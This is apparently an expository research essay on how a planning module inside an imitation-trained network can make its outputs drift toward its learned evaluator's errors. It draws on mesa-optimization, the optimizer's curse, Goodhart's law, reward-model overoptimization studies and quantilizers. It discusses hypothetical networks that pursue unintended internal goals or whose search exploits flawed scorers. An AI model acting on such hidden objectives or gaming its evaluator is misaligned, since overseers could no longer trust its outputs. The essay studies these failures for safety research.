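# Leakage of a planning module's objective into the outputs of a trained imitator

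## An imitator with a planning module inside it

Imitation training adjusts a neural network, the imitator, until its answers to a set of questions closely match those given by a chosen person or system, the overseer. Nobody specifies how the imitator should arrive at an answer, and for hard questions training may produce a planning module, a part of the network that generates several candidates, scores them with a learned evaluator and passes on one with a high score. The evaluator will have errors, and selecting for high scores partly selects for those errors. The imitator may then give answers that the overseer would never give, and these departures will lean toward whatever the evaluator overrates. Such departures are called leakage.

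The problem is narrower than the familiar one of an AI system with a badly chosen goal. An imitator's designers trained it only to copy somebody's answers and gave it nothing to maximize. Imitation was appealing partly because it seemed to leave no room for a search that goes wrong.

### Learning from an overseer

In the simplest version, each training example pairs a question x with the overseer's answer y. The imitator assigns a probability q(y | x) to every possible answer, and training lowers the loss, which is the average of −log q(y | x) over the data. The overseer may answer the same question differently on different days, with probabilities p(y | x). With enough data, the loss is lowest when q equals p. The loss depends only on the output probabilities, so two imitators that assign the same probabilities have the same loss, even if their internal machinery is quite different.

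The overseer can be one person or a person with helpers. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed giving the person helpers for tasks that no unaided person could demonstrate or judge. Amplification builds a stronger overseer from a person and many calls to the current model. Distillation trains a model to imitate that overseer.

Suppose an engineer has a hundred-page design document and wants to know the largest risks in carrying it out. She asks the current model a series of smaller questions, each about a few pages, such as what depends on this pump and what happens if it stops. She reads the answers and writes her own answer to the large question. That question and her answer become one training pair. The next model learns to answer the large question directly, and she can then use it as her assistant on something harder.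 *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls this process imitative amplification, in which a model M is repeatedly trained to imitate Amp(M), a human answering a question with access to M. This training is much the same as what is called distillation elsewhere in machine learning, which Anthropic defines as training a model to imitate another model's outputs.

At the start of the loop, the model's answers are random, so the person does all the work, and the model learns the simple answers she can give alone. She can then use the model's help to answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns from those answers in turn, so its training target keeps changing. Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a directed graph of 64 vertices, with a hand-written algorithm in place of the person.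 The model learned all five almost as fast as a model trained on the true answers. It needed tens of thousands of worked decompositions, while ordinary training needed tens of millions of examples. Christiano and colleagues note that, because an algorithm did the decomposing, the experiments leave open whether people can split up real questions in this way.

A passing remark in the paper matters more for leakage. The tree of subquestions serves only to produce training data, and the procedure the model learns "will generally not mirror the structure used in training". The model might instead work on the whole problem at once, using its own shortcuts. The paper describes this as an advantage, because solving a problem in independent pieces is often inefficient. But a designer who understands every step the overseer took may still know nothing about the steps inside the imitator. Iterated amplification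 also lacks the external objective, such as winning at Go, that search optimizes in the game-playing systems it resembles. Its only standard is the way the person combines the answers she gets.

### Why a predictor might have to plan

The suspicion that an imitator could contain a planner nobody designed comes from an older debate about act-based systems. An act-based system chooses each action according to what its overseer would do or approve of, whereas a goal-directed system chooses actions for their expected results. Advocates hoped that act-based systems would avoid the dangers of goal-directed ones. *Possibility of act-based agents*, by IssaRice, collects doubts about this hope, including a quoted claim that a predictor that can predict a human in a room "is using some kind of consequentialist machinery internally". "Consequentialist" here describes anything that chooses by expected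 results, not an ethical theory.

Paul Christiano, who favoured the act-based approach, restated this argument in an online comment, credited it to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the approach, and accepted most of it. According to the argument, people working on a hard problem constantly choose what to attend to, which method to try and which topics to drop, based on what they expect to gain. Some prediction problems do not require such choices; Christiano passed on a rough rule that a network can learn directly whatever a person can do in a tenth of a second. But predicting the behaviour of an intelligent agent seems to be the standard example of a problem that does require them. So anyone who claims to need "just" a predictor of people still faces the difficulty. If the designers do not deliberately build the consequentialist part, which makes these choices, the model will probably contain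 it anyway, and they will understand it less because a blind search over models produced it.

Christiano's opponents then inferred that researchers must understand such reasoning in theory before they can build a safe predictor. Christiano thought this inference was weak. He argued that a system that defers to people can correct its mistaken assumptions later, and that it made sense to start with the faults of existing training methods. The two sides held similar views on whether the machinery would be there and disagreed mainly about what to do.

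The case for expecting a planning module inside an imitator depends on how long the overseer thinks. A network can predict the weather without anyone giving it a weather module, and it is not obvious why predicting a planner should be different. But suppose the overseer is a mathematician who spends two weeks on a question and answers it by breaking it into parts. A network that predicts her answer has far too little computation to simulate her brain, so it must reach the result another way. If it breaks the question into unhelpful parts, its prediction will be wrong. Whatever inside it selects which intermediate results to compute is already doing a planner's work, though the steps may look nothing like hers. This argument is weak for answers she would give in a few seconds, and it gets stronger with every round of amplification, since each round produces answers that took more thinking.

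Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, reached a similar place from the side of the training algorithm. They measured optimization in bits, one bit for each halving of the space of possibilities. Suppose that training has P bits to spend and that the environment contains N different situations, each of which calls for its own behaviour. Training can spend f(r) bits on building a network that does r bits of searching whenever it runs, and the remainder on tuning the behaviour directly. Tuning has to cover all N situations, while a search at run time goes wholly into the situation at hand. Each situation therefore gets

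(P − f(r)) / N + r

bits in total. As N grows the first term shrinks, and the best policy for training is to raise r. The authors call this a toy model with many questionable assumptions, and it is one, but the shape of the argument fits an overseer who answers questions of every sort.

They also argued that a general method for finding routes through mazes has a shorter description than a turn-by-turn route through a large maze. Training that favours short descriptions may therefore find the method even if the network is trained on only one maze. Similarly, chess has an enormous number of positions, but one strategy, search guided by rules of thumb, plays well in all of them. A penalty on running time, however, should favour stored rules of thumb over search, and they thought that most networks of 2019 relied on such rules. They also noted that predicting human behaviour might require "a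 process similar to human judgment" inside the predictor.

The short post *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* argues that a flexible model with a preference for simple explanations, trained on human decisions, should learn something close to the planning process behind those decisions, but not exactly that process. For example, the person may plan over a limited stretch of time, while the model learns a version without the limit. The post expresses uncertainty about how much this matters and lists reasons it might not: the approximation may be good enough, its mistakes may be harmless, and designers could restrict the class of models to exclude planners. *Interpreting emergent planning in model-free reinforcement learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found a network that does learn to plan, though it was trained by reward and not by imitation.

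### The four parts of a planning module

According to Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, consequentialist reasoning requires predicting the outcomes of actions, ranking those outcomes, searching for actions that lead to high-ranking ones, and outputting the actions found. A slightly different division makes it easier to trace an error through a network. The proposer generates candidates. The evaluator gives each candidate a single score that combines prediction and ranking. The selector is the rule that turns scores into a choice. The readout is the rest of the network, which turns the chosen candidate into the final output.

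A chess teacher can serve as the overseer. She answers questions of the form "What should White play here?", and an imitator learns from a large stock of her answers. In one position Black has left a pawn undefended as bait, and a queen that takes it will never get out again. The teacher would move her rook. The proposer generates her rook move, a quiet pawn advance and the capture. The evaluator's training included thousands of positions in which a free pawn was simply a free pawn, and very few traps like this one. With invented numbers, on a scale where 1 is a certain win for White and 0 a certain loss, the candidates might look like this:

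| Candidate | Evaluator's score | True worth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rook to the open file | 0.55 | 0.60 | −0.05 |
| Pawn advance | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.00 |
| Queen takes pawn | 0.80 | 0.20 | +0.60 |

The capture is an overrated candidate, meaning its score is far above its true worth. A selector that takes the highest score will choose it. A gentler selector might draw at random, with each candidate's chance proportional to exp(score / τ), where a smaller τ favours the top scores more strongly. This selector picks the capture 46 per cent of the time at τ = 0.5 and 88 per cent of the time at τ = 0.1. The term "search effort" covers both generating more candidates and favouring the top scores more strongly. If the proposer never generates the capture, the evaluator's mistake about it does no damage.

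The module's selection criterion, meaning what it selects for, is the evaluator's score, including any errors in it. A move's true worth appears nowhere inside the network. The module therefore met its criterion perfectly when it chose the move that lost the queen, and it is slightly inaccurate to describe it as looking for good moves and sometimes failing.

In the simplest network, the readout then only writes the module's chosen move in the teacher's notation. But the readout also receives information from the rest of the network, and training adjusts it along with everything else. If the data held enough positions in which the teacher declined such pawns, the readout may have learned to discount the module's choice to take them and output the rook move instead. An error in the module's choice therefore need not appear in the imitator's answer.

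### Optimizers, selection and control

Much of the vocabulary for describing search inside networks comes from Hubinger and colleagues. They call a system an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective explicitly represented within the system. Training is an optimizer by this definition, since it searches among possible settings of the network's weights. If the network that training finds is also an optimizer, it is called a mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses to select its outputs is its mesa-objective. The definition concerns internal structure, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer even though it reliably keeps water in a bottle, because it doesn't search for anything. The optimizer in this example is the person who designed the cap.

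In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), "mesa-optimizer" means the network, considered as running a certain kind of algorithm. The paper warns against using the term for a subsystem or a little agent inside the network, so a planning module is not a mesa-optimizer. The network around it is one if the readout simply passes on the module's choice, because the module's selection criterion then decides the outputs. If the readout often alters the choice, the case is less clear, because the network contains a search but no single internal score determines the outputs. The paper's definition does not settle such mixed cases, and the paper concedes that nobody has a general and precise definition of "optimizer".

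Abram Demski objected in *Selection vs Control* that the paper covered only half of what people mean by optimization. A selection process can construct any candidate, get feedback on how good it is, and try another, and only the final choice counts. A control process has only one run. For example, a heat-seeking missile reads its sensors and moves its fins, but it can't go back and compare its path with others. A thermostat is also a controller, and a plant is one too, more or less. None of these has to contain a search, though some pursue their targets very effectively.

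A controller can contain a selector. A chess program is a controller from the outside, because it plays a single game in which every move counts, but inside it compares many moves before playing one. Demski observes that one can judge such a program by how well its choices score within its own model of the world or by how well they turn out in reality, and that the search "can only do as well as its model can tell it". In the trapped queen example, the module did its job as a selector, but the result was disastrous advice for a player with the white pieces.

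Demski considered the distinction unfinished and allowed that it may separate two kinds of analysis better than two kinds of object. In a reply to the post, a co-author of the 2019 paper endorsed the distinction and gave a tentative reason to focus on selection anyway. He suggested that a selector given a very different input will still pick something that scores well on its objective, whereas a controller seems more likely to stop working. He had low confidence in this, but if he is right, a planning module will keep searching competently in situations where nobody has checked its evaluator.

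### What counts as leakage

An imitator can give bad answers for many reasons, and two of them are easy to confuse with leakage.

In one case, the whole network pursues a goal. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained to reach the doors of mazes in which every door happens to be red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, it might skilfully head for the red objects. Its goal would direct everything it does. The planner without a time limit in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* is another example. IssaRice records a fear of the same kind, that goal-directed machinery inside an act-based system might eventually overpower the layer around it. The chess imitator, by contrast, has no goal of its own. It uses its module as a tool to work out what the teacher would play, and no part of the network benefits from the lost queen.

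The other is faithful copying. Suppose the teacher herself falls for the trap. An imitator that recommends the capture is then doing precisely what its training asked of it, however bad the advice. The fault lies with the overseer, and a better imitator would reproduce it more exactly. (An overseer that itself searches can acquire such faults by the same route as the module.)

Leakage is what remains when a module serves as a tool, its evaluator overrates something, and the imitator's answers depart from the overseer's in that direction. Where the candidates are themselves possible answers, one can write this down. Let s(x, c) be the evaluator's score for candidate c on question x, let v(x, c) be the candidate's true worth, and let e = s − v be the error. With p and q as before for the overseer's and the imitator's probabilities, the tilt on question x is

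L(x) = Σ q(c | x) e(x, c) − Σ p(c | x) e(x, c),

where both sums run over all candidates. A positive L means that the imitator's answers contain more of the evaluator's overrating than the overseer's answers do. In the chess position the teacher always moves the rook, which has an error of −0.05. An imitator that always captures has L = 0.60 + 0.05 = 0.65. One that moves the rook nine times in ten and captures the tenth time has L = 0.065. If the imitator copies the teacher exactly, L is zero no matter how bad the evaluator is, and it is zero as well for a perfect copy of a teacher who falls into traps.

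The formula relies on a candidate's true worth, which is clear enough in chess. For a question about the risks in a design, true worth has to mean something like the overseer's own verdict on the candidate after examining it fully, and that can't be looked up. A positive L does not prove that a module was responsible. A network that does no planning might take too many pawns simply because its training data contained few traps, and an evaluator trained on the same data would share the bias. To call the bias leakage, one must also show that the output followed the module's choice.

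The lost queen appears in the imitator's answers only if two things happen. First, the search must find an overrated candidate and prefer it to the sound ones, which depends on the proposer, the evaluator's errors and the search effort. Second, that choice must pass through a readout that training has shaped on the overseer's real answers. If the readout discounts overrated candidates, the imitator's answers will look like the overseer's even when the module often chooses them. A module that errs in only one position out of a thousand can still lose the queen there if nothing after it changes the move.

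## Why the top-scored candidate tends to be an overrated one

When a selector takes the candidate with the highest score, that score tends to be too high, even if the errors across all candidates average out to zero. So the lost queen in the chess example was not just bad luck, even though the evaluator was nearly right about the other two moves.

### The optimizer's curse

Suppose a company must choose one of three projects, each with a true worth of zero. Analysts estimate each project's worth separately, and their errors are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. The company picks the project with the highest estimate. The highest of three such estimates averages 0.85, so on average the company expects 0.85 from a project worth zero.

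Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The optimizer's curse*. They showed that anyone who takes estimates at face value and selects the highest should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased.

The average disappointment shrinks as the options' true worths move further apart. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) fixes a simulation error that had made the effect look too small. With the three true worths one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 originally printed, and the company picks the best project 73 per cent of the time. With the true worths three standard deviations apart, the disappointment falls to 0.07 and the company picks the best project 98 per cent of the time. Estimation errors are more likely to determine the choice when options are nearly tied, and a planning module working on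 a hard question will probably face many near ties.

### More candidates, with normal errors

If the errors are normal and independent of true worth, searching harder does not make the choice worse, even though it selects more strongly for error.

Let each candidate's true worth be a draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Let the evaluator's error be an independent normal draw with mean 0 and variance s². (Here s is a fixed number, the typical size of an error, and not the score function of the earlier formula.) The score is the sum of the two, so it has variance 1 + s². Among n candidates, the highest score averages

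m(n) √(1 + s²),

where m(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a standard normal distribution. It grows slowly: m(10) is 1.54, m(100) is 2.51 and m(1,000) is 3.24.

When two independent normal quantities with mean zero add up to a known total, each accounts on average for a share proportional to its variance. A candidate with score t therefore has an expected true worth of t / (1 + s²). For the top-scored candidate this gives

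expected true worth = m(n) / √(1 + s²).

With s = 1, half of the winning score is error on average. The best of ten candidates has an average score of 2.2 and an average true worth of 1.1. For the best of a thousand, these averages rise to 4.6 and 2.3, so the overstatement and the true worth both roughly double. Someone who uses the chosen candidate and ignores its score therefore gains from every increase in search effort, though less than they would with a perfect evaluator.

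The standard Bayesian correction for this overestimation moves each score toward the typical value, and moves it further when the scores are noisier. If the true values follow a standard normal distribution and the noise is normal with mean zero and variance s², this means dividing every score by 1 + s². The corrected scores no longer overstate the true values on average, but their order is the same, so the selector picks the same candidate.

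The remedy can change which candidate is chosen when the errors are distributed differently. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an example in which true worth has variance 1 and every score is either 10 too high or 10 too low, with even odds. Scores of 11 and −9 both almost certainly belong to candidates worth 1. A Bayesian evaluator would rank these candidates equally, but a selector using raw scores would put them 20 points apart. However, the correction requires an accurate description of the errors, and an evaluator that had one would have few serious errors left. Demski and Garrabrant also doubt that any prior can account for the faults of proposals that a search has optimized to look good under that same prior.

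### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". Most people know a later version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates several mechanisms that go by this name, two of which require only selection on an imperfect score.

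Regressional Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse. The score equals true worth plus noise, so selecting for a high score selects for both high worth and noise that inflates the score. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable because it occurs with any inexact measure.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches candidates for which the usual relation between score and worth no longer holds. Sometimes the evaluator has learned too simple a rule, such as a straight line fitted to the early part of a curve, which is accurate for ordinary candidates but badly wrong for the extreme ones that a search selects. In other cases the relation itself changes past some point. For example, a wind gauge may read correctly up to its design limit and too low beyond it, so that its readings no longer indicate how much damage the wind does. The trapped queen is also an example of extremal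 Goodhart.

(In the remaining two kinds, somebody intervenes on the measure and so breaks its link to the goal, or another agent manipulates it. A module that scores candidates and passes one on can go wrong without either.)

Regressional error is easier to notice early because it is present from the start and grows smoothly with search effort. Extremal error, as Demski and Garrabrant point out, may be invisible under weak search and then appear suddenly when the search becomes strong enough to reach the region where the evaluator fails.

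### One severely overrated candidate in a thousand

A small change to the normal model shows both kinds at once. Keep s = 1, but let one in every 1,000 candidates that the proposer generates have a score of 10 and a true worth of −5. The rest follow the normal model. Ordinary scores have a standard deviation of about 1.4, so practically none reaches 10, and the selector will take a severely overrated candidate whenever the proposer has generated one. Among n candidates the chance of this is 1 − 0.999ⁿ. Otherwise the choice is worth m(n)/√2 on average, as before. The expected true worth is therefore

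0.999ⁿ · m(n)/√2 − 5 (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| Candidates considered | Chance of choosing a severely overrated one | Average score of the choice | Average true worth of the choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0% | 2.3 | 1.0 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 4.2 | 1.1 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 8.0 | −2.3 |

The true worth of the top-scored candidate peaks at about 1.3, with around 45 candidates, and falls below zero at around 350, while its score rises steadily.

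Ordinary tests would barely reveal the problem. The severe errors reduce the share of random pairs of candidates that the evaluator ranks correctly from 75 per cent to about 74.9 per cent, and the correlation between score and true worth falls only from 0.71 to 0.65. A tester would have to look at the top-scored candidates to notice the problem.

The example puts its large errors in by hand, but an error distribution with heavy enough tails can produce much the same result. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses a score that is the sum of a candidate's true worth and a random error. Normally distributed errors give only a weak Goodhart effect. If the error follows a power law with a heavier tail than that of true worth, then among the top scores, a higher score goes with a lower true worth. This happens because extreme errors are then much more common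 than extraordinary candidates, so a very high score most likely belongs to an ordinary candidate with an extreme error.

Curves that rise and then fall have been familiar in work on language models since 2022, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured them with models of the GPT-3 generation in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgements were too expensive to collect in bulk, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's preferences between pairs of answers. They then took the answer that a small model scored highest out of n and scored it with the gold model.

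They measured search effort by the KL divergence between the chosen answers and the original ones, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For the best of n it is log n − (n − 1)/n nats, which makes 10, 100 and 1,000 candidates about 1.4, 3.6 and 5.9 nats. Writing d for the square root of this divergence, they found that the gold score followed

d (α − βd),

with α and β depending on the small model. They settled on this formula from data with n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so their gold scores fell later and more slowly.

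Gao and colleagues also derived the normal case, in which true worth always rises with the score. That case can't explain why their gold scores eventually fell, which they thought was mostly due to extremal Goodhart. For example, a reward model might learn that longer answers are better, which is true in its training data, and keep rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

### Searching by small steps

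In the running example, every candidate is an independent draw, so the chance of getting a severely overrated one doesn't depend on how closely it resembles a sensible answer. A planning module might instead search locally, starting from one candidate and making small changes, keeping each change only if it raises the score.

In a simple example, candidates lie on a line from 0 to 100. True worth peaks at 30, but the evaluator's scores also have a narrow false peak at 80. A local search that starts at 20 and moves one unit at a time will stop at 30, because both neighbours score lower. It would stay there even with a thousand more steps, whereas a thousand random draws from the line would almost certainly include one on the false peak. But if the false peak is at 33 and its slope begins at 30, the local search will climb it too.

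Nearby errors are common in neural networks. An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a network's output changes a great deal, and Gao and colleagues cite demonstrations of such inputs for all kinds of networks. Simple arithmetic suggests why small steps can find these errors. Suppose 1,000 numbers describe a candidate, and the evaluator is slightly wrong about each, so that moving any one by 0.01 in the right direction adds 0.01 to the score and nothing to the candidate's true worth. Moving them all that way adds 10. Moving each in a random direction typically changes the score by only about 0.3, because most of the effects cancel. Random sampling would practically never produce the coordinated change, but a search that follows the slope of the score produces it at once.

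Local search protects against isolated, distant errors but is more vulnerable than random sampling to errors made of many small parts. The danger of a search therefore depends on both the number of candidates and how the proposer gets from one candidate to the next.

### A robot planner and its learned scorer

The most detailed measurements of a planner exploiting its evaluator come from robotics. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, studied simulated robots that plan by searching against a reward model learned from preferences. Their planner starts from the plan that a cloned policy, a network trained to imitate recorded behaviour, would follow. It makes 256 noisy copies of that plan, each 20 steps long, and a learned scorer rates every copy. The planner averages the copies, weighting each in proportion to exp(score / τ), then carries out the first action of the average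 and starts again. The search is gentle at τ = 3 and hard at τ = 0.01, where nearly all the weight goes to the top-scored copy.

The scorers were small networks trained on pairs of clips labelled to show which was better. For two simulated walkers, the labels came from crowd workers, who agreed with the true ranking on 73 per cent of pairs for HalfCheetah and 64 per cent for Hopper. For a robot arm that had to open a drawer or slide a plate, most labels came from a noisy program that agreed with the true ranking on 86 to 88 per cent of pairs. The two researchers also labelled several hundred arm clips without knowing the answers. On drawer pairs where they expressed a preference, they were right more than 97 per cent of the time.

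In the main experiments the planner predicted the robot's movements with the true simulator, so the scorer was the only learned part of the search that could mislead it. For comparison, Bakshi and Bose ran the same planner with the true reward as a perfect scorer. The averages below are true returns, and higher is better.

| | Cheetah, crowd labels | Hopper, crowd labels | Drawer, 500 program labels | Drawer, 300 human labels | Plate, 500 program labels |
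|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloned policy, no planner | 412 | 502 | 898 | 898 | 1,111 |
| Learned scorer, gentle search | 480 | 468 | 707 | 851 | 950 |
| Learned scorer, hard search | 262 | 356 | 504 | 216 | 436 |
| Perfect scorer, hard search | 980 | 396 | 1,090 | 1,090 | 1,139 |

Hard search against a learned scorer did worse than gentle search in every column, and worse than no planner at all. With the human labels, the cloned policy opened the drawer in all 10 runs, while the planner under hard search opened it in 0 of 20. The arm pulled about 10 centimetres short of the handle. With the program's labels, the arm sometimes parked in a corner of the workspace that the scorer rated highly but no training clip had reached.

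The results with the perfect scorer show that search itself was seldom the problem. On the cheetah, search with this scorer more than doubled the cloned policy's return. The exception was the hopper, where hard search hurt performance even with the true reward, because the robot usually fell over too late for a 20-step plan to include the fall. Search also didn't always exploit the learned scorer's errors. In another task, opening a window, harder search helped with every quantity of labels.

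The scorer in these experiments is separate from any imitator. The cloned policy learned by imitation, but the researchers added the planner afterwards and did not then train the robot's actions to match a demonstrator's. The results therefore show that search exploits a learned evaluator, but not that a planner's objective leaks into a trained imitator's outputs.

### How much gain a planner can guarantee

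Bakshi and Bose also worked out how far a search can go before an imperfect scorer might make it harmful. Suppose the planner has N proposals and initially gives each the same weight. Selection multiplies the weight of each proposal by some factor w, and these factors average 1. The gain from selection, in score or in true return, is the average of (w − 1) times the score or the true return. Subtracting one from the other leaves the average of (w − 1) times the error. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

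|scored gain − true gain| ≤ σ √χ²,

where σ is the standard deviation of the error across the proposals and χ² is the average of (w − 1)².

The quantity √χ² measures how far selection has moved the weights. It is zero if the planner weights all proposals equally, about 1.7 if it spreads its weight evenly over the best 64 of 256 proposals, and about 16 if it takes only the best one. An error that all proposals share has no effect, because it doesn't change their order. In the worst case, the error overrates each proposal in proportion to the extra weight selection gives it, and the bound holds with equality.

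The same inequality limits the scored gain to the standard deviation of the scores times √χ². So if the errors vary at least as much across the proposals as the scores do, the possible loss is at least as large as the scored gain, whatever the weights. The planner then can't guarantee any gain, and it does best not to search. In suitable units, it can guarantee some gain exactly when scores and true returns correlate positively across the proposals.

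If the errors vary less than the scores, the guaranteed gain rises with search effort at first and then falls. The best weights are zero below a cutoff score and rise in a straight line above it, at the temperature where

τ √χ² = σ.

A planner can compute the left-hand side from its own weights and use it to decide when to stop, but someone has to supply σ, the standard deviation of the errors. This rule favors high scores much less strongly than taking the top-scored proposal does. If the scores of the N candidates are normally distributed, the top score exceeds the average by an amount that grows roughly as √(2 log N), while the possible loss grows as √(N − 1), so considering more candidates makes the guarantee worse without limit. In the running example, the errors have a standard deviation of 1.1 and the scores have one of 1.4. A search that favors high scores only slightly can guarantee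 a small gain there, but the bound allows a loss of up to 35 points from taking the best of 1,000 candidates.

When Bakshi and Bose gave the rule the true error spread, selection lost no true return at any of the 2,042 robot states they examined. Hard search with the usual exponential weights gained more on average in ten of thirteen settings, but at its worst states it lost between 1.6 and 8.0 standard deviations of true return. A robot that replans at every step has many chances to meet such a state. The rule's guarantee covers only the choice among proposals at one moment, so it would not have prevented the hopper from falling beyond the end of its plan.

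### Why held-out accuracy gave no warning

The usual way to check a learned scorer is to hold back some of the labelled pairs and measure how often it ranks them correctly. Here a tenth were held back, and the exploited scorers ranked between 75 and 97 per cent of them correctly. The most accurate scorer was trained on human labels, and the drawer stayed shut when it was used.

Held-out pairs resemble the training pairs, so accuracy on them can be a poor guide to how well a scorer ranks the planner's own proposals. The drawer scorer with 500 labels ranked 88 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.07 with true return across the planner's proposals. The hopper scorer had a correlation of only 0.08 at single steps on its labelled data, but 0.66 on the proposals. A scorer that read camera images ranked 87 per cent of held-out pairs correctly, but hard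 search against it opened the drawer in only one of ten runs.

The person also could not tell which clip was better in 55 of the 300 pairs, and the accuracy figure of over 97 per cent excludes them. Bakshi and Bose replaced the human labels with the true order. With all 300 pairs, hard search opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. With only the pairs the person had decided, it never opened the drawer, even though all of those pairs were correctly ordered. Dropping 55 random pairs instead did not do the same damage. The planner chooses among slightly different versions of one plan, so it depends on the close comparisons that the person had skipped.

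Bakshi and Bose interpret the failures they saw as a mixture of the two kinds of Goodhart, but don't claim to have proven this mechanism. On the drawer with program labels, the scorer's estimate of what the robot actually did rose as the true return fell, which looks like the extremal kind. On the plate, and with human labels, the estimate fell along with the true return. The plans had looked good when the planner chose them but did not hold up once it replanned, as the optimizer's curse would predict.

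### What helped

Increasing the number of program labels to 2,000 made hard search safe on the drawer task, but on the plate task it still lowered the return to 319. A cautious ensemble, which averages five scorers and subtracts their disagreement, restored the return on the drawer task with 500 labels to 801, and the drawer opened every time. The ensemble barely helped when the scorers were trained on human labels, succeeding only once in ten attempts. Scorers trained on the same labels share mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true spread of errors by a factor of up to 2.8.

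The safest remedy was the stopping rule with a measured σ. Bakshi and Bose took 100 pairs of the planner's proposals, ranked each pair by true return, and calculated the share c that the scorers ordered correctly. If scores and true returns are normally distributed, the correlation between them is ρ = sin(π(c − ½)), and σ is the spread of the scores times √(1 − ρ²). If the scorers ordered 75 pairs correctly, ρ would be 0.71 and σ about 0.71 of the spread of the scores. With this rule the robot succeeded in every drawer and plate run and kept 86 to 94 per cent of the cloned policy's return.

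That is safe, but still below what the robot achieved with no planner. With the human-label scorers, the rule switched the search off. On the window, it missed gains that harder search would have produced, but it improved the hopper from 502 to 539.

It also relied on an oracle to rank proposals by true return, which nobody can do for a real robot. When the person who had labelled the training clips ranked the 100 pairs instead, the rule gave the scorer too much weight and the drawer opened in 5 of 10 runs, because someone who shares the scorer's mistakes can't detect them. With the other researcher's rankings, the rule relied on the scorer less and the drawer opened in all 10. Correcting for the pairs that the first person had called ties also restored all 10 successes, so part of the problem was that people don't choose between candidates that look close.

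The largest improvement came when Bakshi and Bose used half of their 500 labels on clips of the planner's own behaviour. Hard search then averaged 834 on the drawer instead of 504, and with the cautious ensemble it reached 975, above the cloned policy. Training an imitator on the overseer's answers might correct a module's errors in a related way, if the module's bad choices reach the output during training.

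These were simulated tasks with small scorers, two human labellers and mostly ten runs per setting, so the exact figures may not apply to larger systems. The finding that held-out accuracy is a poor predictor of behaviour under search seems more reliable. It held for several tasks and label sources, and it is to be expected, because errors too rare to affect accuracy much can still determine which candidate scores highest.

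### Quantilizers

An older proposal, the quantilizer, limits the search without measuring the evaluator's errors on each set of candidates. It takes a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to perform, sorts them by score and draws at random from the top fraction f. Jessica Taylor developed the idea at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which introduced it in *New paper: "Quantilizers"* (2015).

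The guarantee holds because drawing from the top fraction f of the trusted distribution raises the probability of any action by a factor of at most 1/f. If overrating averages at most c across that distribution, it averages at most c/f across the actions the quantilizer selects. That limit is 10c for the top 10 per cent and 100c for the top 1 per cent.

In the running example, a candidate drawn from the top 10 per cent has a 1 per cent chance of being severely overrated and an expected true worth of about 1.2. In the top 1 per cent, that chance rises to 10 per cent, but the ordinary candidates are better, so the expected worth is still about 1.2. In the top 0.1 per cent, every candidate is severely overrated and the expected worth is −5. Demski and Garrabrant worry that reducing f seems to improve performance until it fails, possibly all at once. It is also unclear where a trusted distribution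 comes from or how anyone would estimate c.

The planner's stopping rule also limits how far selection may move from the proposals. By the rule's measure, a quantilizer has √χ² = √(1/f − 1), which is 3 for the top 10 per cent. This 3 is not directly comparable with the factor of 10 in the other bound, because the first bound uses the spread of the errors and the second uses their average size. Rare, enormous errors affect the spread far more. In the running example, the severe errors add only 0.015 to the average overrating but 0.22 to a variance of 1. The stopping rule also allows less search when the evaluator is worse, and none when it is bad enough, whereas a quantilizer uses whatever f its designer chose.

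Neither guarantee extends easily to long sequences of choices. MIRI reports that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. One reason is that each draw from the top 10 per cent can make a bad choice 10 times as likely as under the trusted distribution, so three successive draws can make a bad sequence 1,000 times as likely.

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) found that the guarantee is the best available if the evaluator can overrate actions without limit but underrate them only by a bounded amount. If errors can be arbitrarily large in both directions, only plain imitation of the demonstrations has any guarantee.

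Carey then tried quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed scores, such as one that rewarded a hopping robot for leaning forward. The quantilizers beat agents trained to maximize the flawed score on all three tasks. On the hopper, only the strictest quantilizer, which drew from the top 1 per cent, clearly beat plain imitation. On the other two tasks, quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. One of those two was a pinball game, the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee.

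## Whether trained networks contain such modules

Bakshi and Bose built their robot planner by hand and attached it to an already trained imitator. Leakage requires training itself to produce a proposer, an evaluator and a selector inside the network that gives the answers. Researchers have looked for such parts mainly in networks that play games, where they can check a suspected plan against the moves that follow. Most of these networks learned from rewards rather than from an overseer's answers. They show what training can produce in a network, but training by imitation might produce something else.

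### A puzzle network that behaves like a planner

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes around a walled grid until each one stands on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable. In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning* (2019), Guez, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on 900,000 four-box levels. They used reinforcement learning, with rewards for placing boxes and finishing levels and a small penalty for every step.

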